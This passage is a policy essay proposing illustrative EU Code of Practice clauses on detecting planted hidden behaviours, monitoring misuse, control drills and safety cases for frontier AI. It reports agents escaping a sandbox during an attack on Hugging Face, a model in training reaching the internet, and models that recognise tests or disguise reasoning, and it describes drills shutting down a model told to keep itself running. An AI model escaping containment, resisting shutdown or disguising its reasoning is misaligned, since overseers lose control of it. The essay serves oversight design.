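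The companies may write their own standards first. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. Following its standards would not create a presumption of conformity in the EU, but the standards could still influence what counts as the state of the art. Three large developers would then be helping to set the standard by which all other developers are judged.

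Lawmakers can move faster than standards bodies when they face a deadline. The Omnibus was proposed in November 2025 and became law in July 2026. But it was meant to simplify the Act, and a proposal to add duties would probably meet more resistance.

### Methods, results and explanations

Campos distinguished two ways to write a standard: prescribe what a company does, or set a goal and verify that the company reached it. A drafter can also combine them by naming a method and letting the company explain why it uses another. Applied to monitoring, the three versions might read as follows:

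- **Method:** "The signatory runs a misuse classifier on every request."
- **Result:** "The signatory detects at least 75% of the harmful sessions that outside testers send."
- **Use or explain:** "The signatory runs a misuse classifier on every request, or explains which other measure detects as much misuse."

An official can check compliance with the first version in an afternoon, but a company could satisfy it with a classifier that catches almost nothing. The second version leaves engineers free to find something better, but it needs a measurement that outsiders can trust, and sometimes there isn't one.

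InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had suggested that developers prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. For the first threshold, the proof would focus on how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI favoured setting the thresholds by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published scores also come from its internal code, so nobody outside can verify them. A regulator relying on perplexity would have to trust the company to say when the duty began.

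The third version suits a technique that works in some cases but not others. It requires more than Measure 3.5, which only requires signatories to take its example methods into account. It fails if the regulator accepts any explanation, so the clause should state what the alternative must achieve.

Whoever writes a result clause also has to pick a number. Paul and Nandy, writing about high-risk systems, propose that a provider declare each threshold openly, derive it from its own documented performance and a floor based on the state of the art, and record the reasons. In two business deployments, their automated checks reproduced everything a manual expert audit had found and cut the labour by roughly 75%. Two deployments are very few, and Paul and Nandy evaluated their own system. Declared numbers would still help the AI Office, because officials could ask why a company chose its threshold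 and compare it with a competitor's.

### Three illustrative clauses

The clauses below are illustrations that don't come from any official draft, and their numbers are starting points for negotiation. Breaking the Code is not itself an infringement, so each clause includes a consequence that the signatory accepts in advance. The Commission could also make these terms binding on a particular company by accepting them as commitments in a structured dialogue.

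Each clause has to state what triggers it, because companies otherwise choose their own triggers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its systemic-risk process to models that the company has deployed externally. It covers internal use only "in some cases", for risks from models getting around oversight. Each clause also names a responsible person. The Code already requires companies to assign responsibility for each risk and, separately, for checking that risk management works.

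> **Interpretability (illustration)**
>
> 1. Before a signatory releases a model that reaches a new risk tier for loss of control, the executive responsible for that risk chooses the detection test or the research option.
> 2. *Detection test.* An independent body plants a different hidden behaviour in each of 46 copies of the model and adds 46 clean copies. The signatory passes if its auditors, without knowing which copies are which, find at least 45 of the behaviours and wrongly flag no more than one clean copy.
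> 3. *Research option.* The signatory spends at least 1% of the cost of the model's final training run on methods for finding hidden behaviours in that model. Within nine months of release, it publishes the methods and all results, including failures, and shows that the methods work on an openly available model.
> 4. For the detection test, the signatory gives the AI Office the auditors' full record, and the independent body scores the test. For the research option, the signatory gives the AI Office its accounts and publications, and an unrelated team chosen by the AI Office repeats the main result on the open model.
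> 5. A signatory that fails applies the safeguards its Framework sets for the next risk tier until it succeeds.
> 6. The research option closes 18 months after the AI Office announces that two unrelated teams have passed the detection test.

Finding 45 of 46 test behaviours would show with 95% confidence that the auditors detect at least 90% of similar behaviours. No published tool comes close to this, so almost every company would choose research at first. The clause would therefore start as a research duty and could become a testing duty once tools are good enough to pass the test.

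The percentage is the weakest part of the clause, because a company could relabel work it was already doing. The Code's drafters dropped a similar indicator for that reason. The clause therefore relies on outside researchers being able to repeat the work, which is harder to fake than an accounting entry. If a training run cost $200 million, the signatory would owe $2 million of such research. Lan and colleagues point to a precedent in biology, where an agreed minimum reporting standard lets researchers interpret and reproduce one another's gene-activity experiments. Tying the research to the signatory's own model also keeps the clause close to Article 55, which could not support a general duty to fund science.

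*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary guide from the University of California, Berkeley, left interpretability methods to a future version but already included guidance on deactivating a system. OpenAI now uses activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But probes look for patterns that someone has already defined, so they would not pass the detection test by themselves.

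A monitoring clause could, for example, apply from the day anyone first uses the model for practical work, inside or outside the company, until the signatory retires it. The executive who owns the risk concerned would be responsible. On servers the signatory controls, automatic checks would cover every session in which the model can use tools and at least 99% of all others. Twice a year, an external evaluator would send 200 realistic harmful sessions through ordinary accounts, and at least 150 would have to reach a human reviewer. No more than one in a million harmless sessions could reach a reviewer, or ten a day if that is more. The system would alert a person within 30 minutes of a severe event, and the signatory would pause the activity unless someone showed within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Both deadlines would have to be met in at least 95% of cases. The signatory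 would keep all alerts, response times and decisions in a store that its staff could not alter and the AI Office could inspect. The evaluator would report directly to the AI Office. A signatory that failed would have 30 days to repair the system and repeat the test. If it failed again, it would have to switch off tool use in the affected service until it passed.

The error rates take into account that serious misuse is rare. A company with two independent checks that each catch 90% of harmful sessions would send about 162 of the 200 to a reviewer and should pass comfortably. A company that just reached 150 would have shown with 95% confidence that its true rate is at least about 69%.

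The deadlines are the ones OpenAI has set itself, and by its own account it can beat them. When a model in training reached the live internet in September, the company's system sent an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. When OpenAI replayed the July attack on Hugging Face through its new monitoring, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. OpenAI chose both cases, and it already understood the attack it replayed.

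The clause requires broader coverage than current practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that OpenAI monitors all internal deployments that use tools, but only "most" internal and external deployments overall. If a customer's terms forbid storing their data, the clause requires the company only to check sessions as they happen.

The permanent record matters because companies often learn what to look for only afterwards. Anthropic needed saved records to find its three break-ins, which it discovered by going back through more than 140,000 test runs, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported.

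> **Control (illustration)** A signatory must run a control drill before it releases a model that reaches a new risk tier, and every six months after that. The executive with authority to stop the model leads the drill, and an external evaluator chooses the day and gives one hour's notice. The signatory must cut off a set of test accounts on every service, including those of cloud partners, within 15 minutes. It must move 1% of ordinary traffic to an earlier version within four hours, with no more than one request in a hundred failing, and show that it has the computing capacity to move the rest. It must also shut down, in a sealed environment, a copy of the model that the evaluator has instructed to keep itself running. The drill succeeds if the signatory meets each deadline and the evaluator can no longer reach the restricted model from the test accounts. The signatory must provide timed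 logs and a current list of every place where the model runs, and the evaluator checks them and reports to the AI Office. A signatory that fails must repeat the drill within 30 days, and until it passes, it may not admit new customers to the model or connect the model to new tools.

This clause requires the least new science, as Anthropic's quick suspension of Fable 5 showed. On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, "a new way to track and stop AI workloads", on its *Safety* news page. The announcement doesn't prove that the tool works under pressure, but a drill would provide some evidence. The third task is the hardest because the model is trying to defeat the switch.

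For a model with published weights, the drill covers only the provider's own servers, so the clause would also need to require a fine-tuning test before release.

### Where the clauses are weakest

Companies will prepare for any test they know is coming. This is harmless for the control drill, because practice makes a company better at switching off its model, but it is a bigger problem for the other two clauses. A company could tune its misuse classifier to last year's 200 attacks, so the evaluator has to write new ones each time and draw some from recent incidents. The body running the detection test has to vary both which behaviours it plants and how it plants them.

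Numbers also go out of date. If detection improves quickly, 150 out of 200 will soon look lax, but putting a higher figure in the Code would require every company to sign again. The drafters could let the AI Office revise the figures in an annex, within limits that signatories accept at the outset. A rule that each company must match its own previous best would avoid revisions, but it would punish companies for doing well. Changes in technique should matter less, because the clauses don't name one. A company whose models stop writing readable reasoning would have to find another way to catch the 150 sessions.

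A smaller developer such as Mistral could fairly object to the cost. Keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which means at least five people on 35-hour contracts. A small company could instead have its software pause a session automatically at every severe alert, accepting more interruptions to save on salaries. The research option scales with the cost of training, but the detection test requires 92 prepared copies of the model whatever the company's revenue. A shared testing body, funded by companies in proportion to revenue, would be fairer than having each company commission its own tests.

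Secrecy is hardest to maintain in the detection test. The independent body should not take a copy of the model's weights off-site, because that would give thieves a second place to steal them from. But if it plants the behaviours on the company's own computers, staff there might see the training data and learn what was planted. The body could work in a locked-down part of the company's systems that the auditors cannot enter, and keep its own record of who enters it, which would reduce the risk but not remove it. Monitoring results are easier to protect. The AI Office needs the exact error rates, but the public only needs to know whether the company passed. Publishing a detailed list of missed attacks would help attackers.

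The remaining risk is false assurance, which could make a clause worse than having none. A company might advertise a pass in the detection test as proof that its model has no hidden aims, so the drafters should set the wording of the claim, for example "found 45 of 46 planted behaviours". Lan and colleagues warn about relying on untried checks, so it would also be sensible to run the detection test for a year or two without consequences.

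A successful drill can also mislead, because it shows that a company can stop its model but not that anyone will give the order. OpenAI had a warning in June and let the evaluation run. The monitoring clause therefore makes a pause the default when nobody can explain a severe alert in time.

### Safety cases

The three clauses would produce evidence, but someone would still have to show how that evidence supports a decision. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, engineers do this with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

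*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments that an advanced AI system is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that its system cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. As models become more capable, the first argument fails and developers have to rely more on the second and third. The second needs working monitoring and a working off switch, and the third would benefit most from interpretability.

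Suppose a developer argues that a model in training will not attack outside systems. It might claim that the sandbox will hold, that a monitor will raise the alarm within 30 minutes if it doesn't, and that staff will then stop the run before any harm occurs. The developer must support these claims with test attacks on the sandbox, a detection test and a timed drill, respectively. It must also show that no single fault could defeat all three safeguards. Under this requirement, OpenAI would have had to record before the attack on Hugging Face that its misuse classifiers were off, and reviewers could have seen that its argument then rested largely on the sandbox.

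OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed that the company and others be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally the documents would amount to full safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation is difficult, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability.

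The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out what the first guidelines recommend:

- clean the training data and penalise cheating, so that the model is not rewarded for it;
- track how often the model recognises a test, with thresholds that block the run;
- hide the model's reasoning from automated graders, so that it does not learn to disguise what it writes;
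- attack the sandbox with versions of the model saved during training;
- store transcripts where nobody can alter them;
- monitor the run live, with a system that can alert staff and pause it automatically.

Several of the guidelines would make good clauses because an official can confirm, for example, that a record is unalterable or that an automatic pause works. How well the blocking thresholds work depends on who sets them, because a company could choose a number it will never reach. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they would not apply to a finished model that employees or customers use.

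By 18 November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. It said the reviewers were its own advisory group, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In September, thezvi doubted that the plan would be enough, but thought that fully carrying it out would put the company "miles ahead" of where things stood. That seems right, but a company writes a safety case to reach a conclusion it wants, so someone without that interest has to look for flaws in the argument. An external evaluator could do this under the Code, and the AI Office could then check whether the company answered each objection.

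The Code already requires something similar at release, since the Model Report must justify accepting the risks and state what would invalidate that justification. OpenAI's proposal would require the argument earlier, at training, where the Act's reach is disputed. The safest way to impose a binding duty to write a safety case before training would therefore be to amend the Act. OpenAI could write the requirement into its own Framework without waiting for an amendment.
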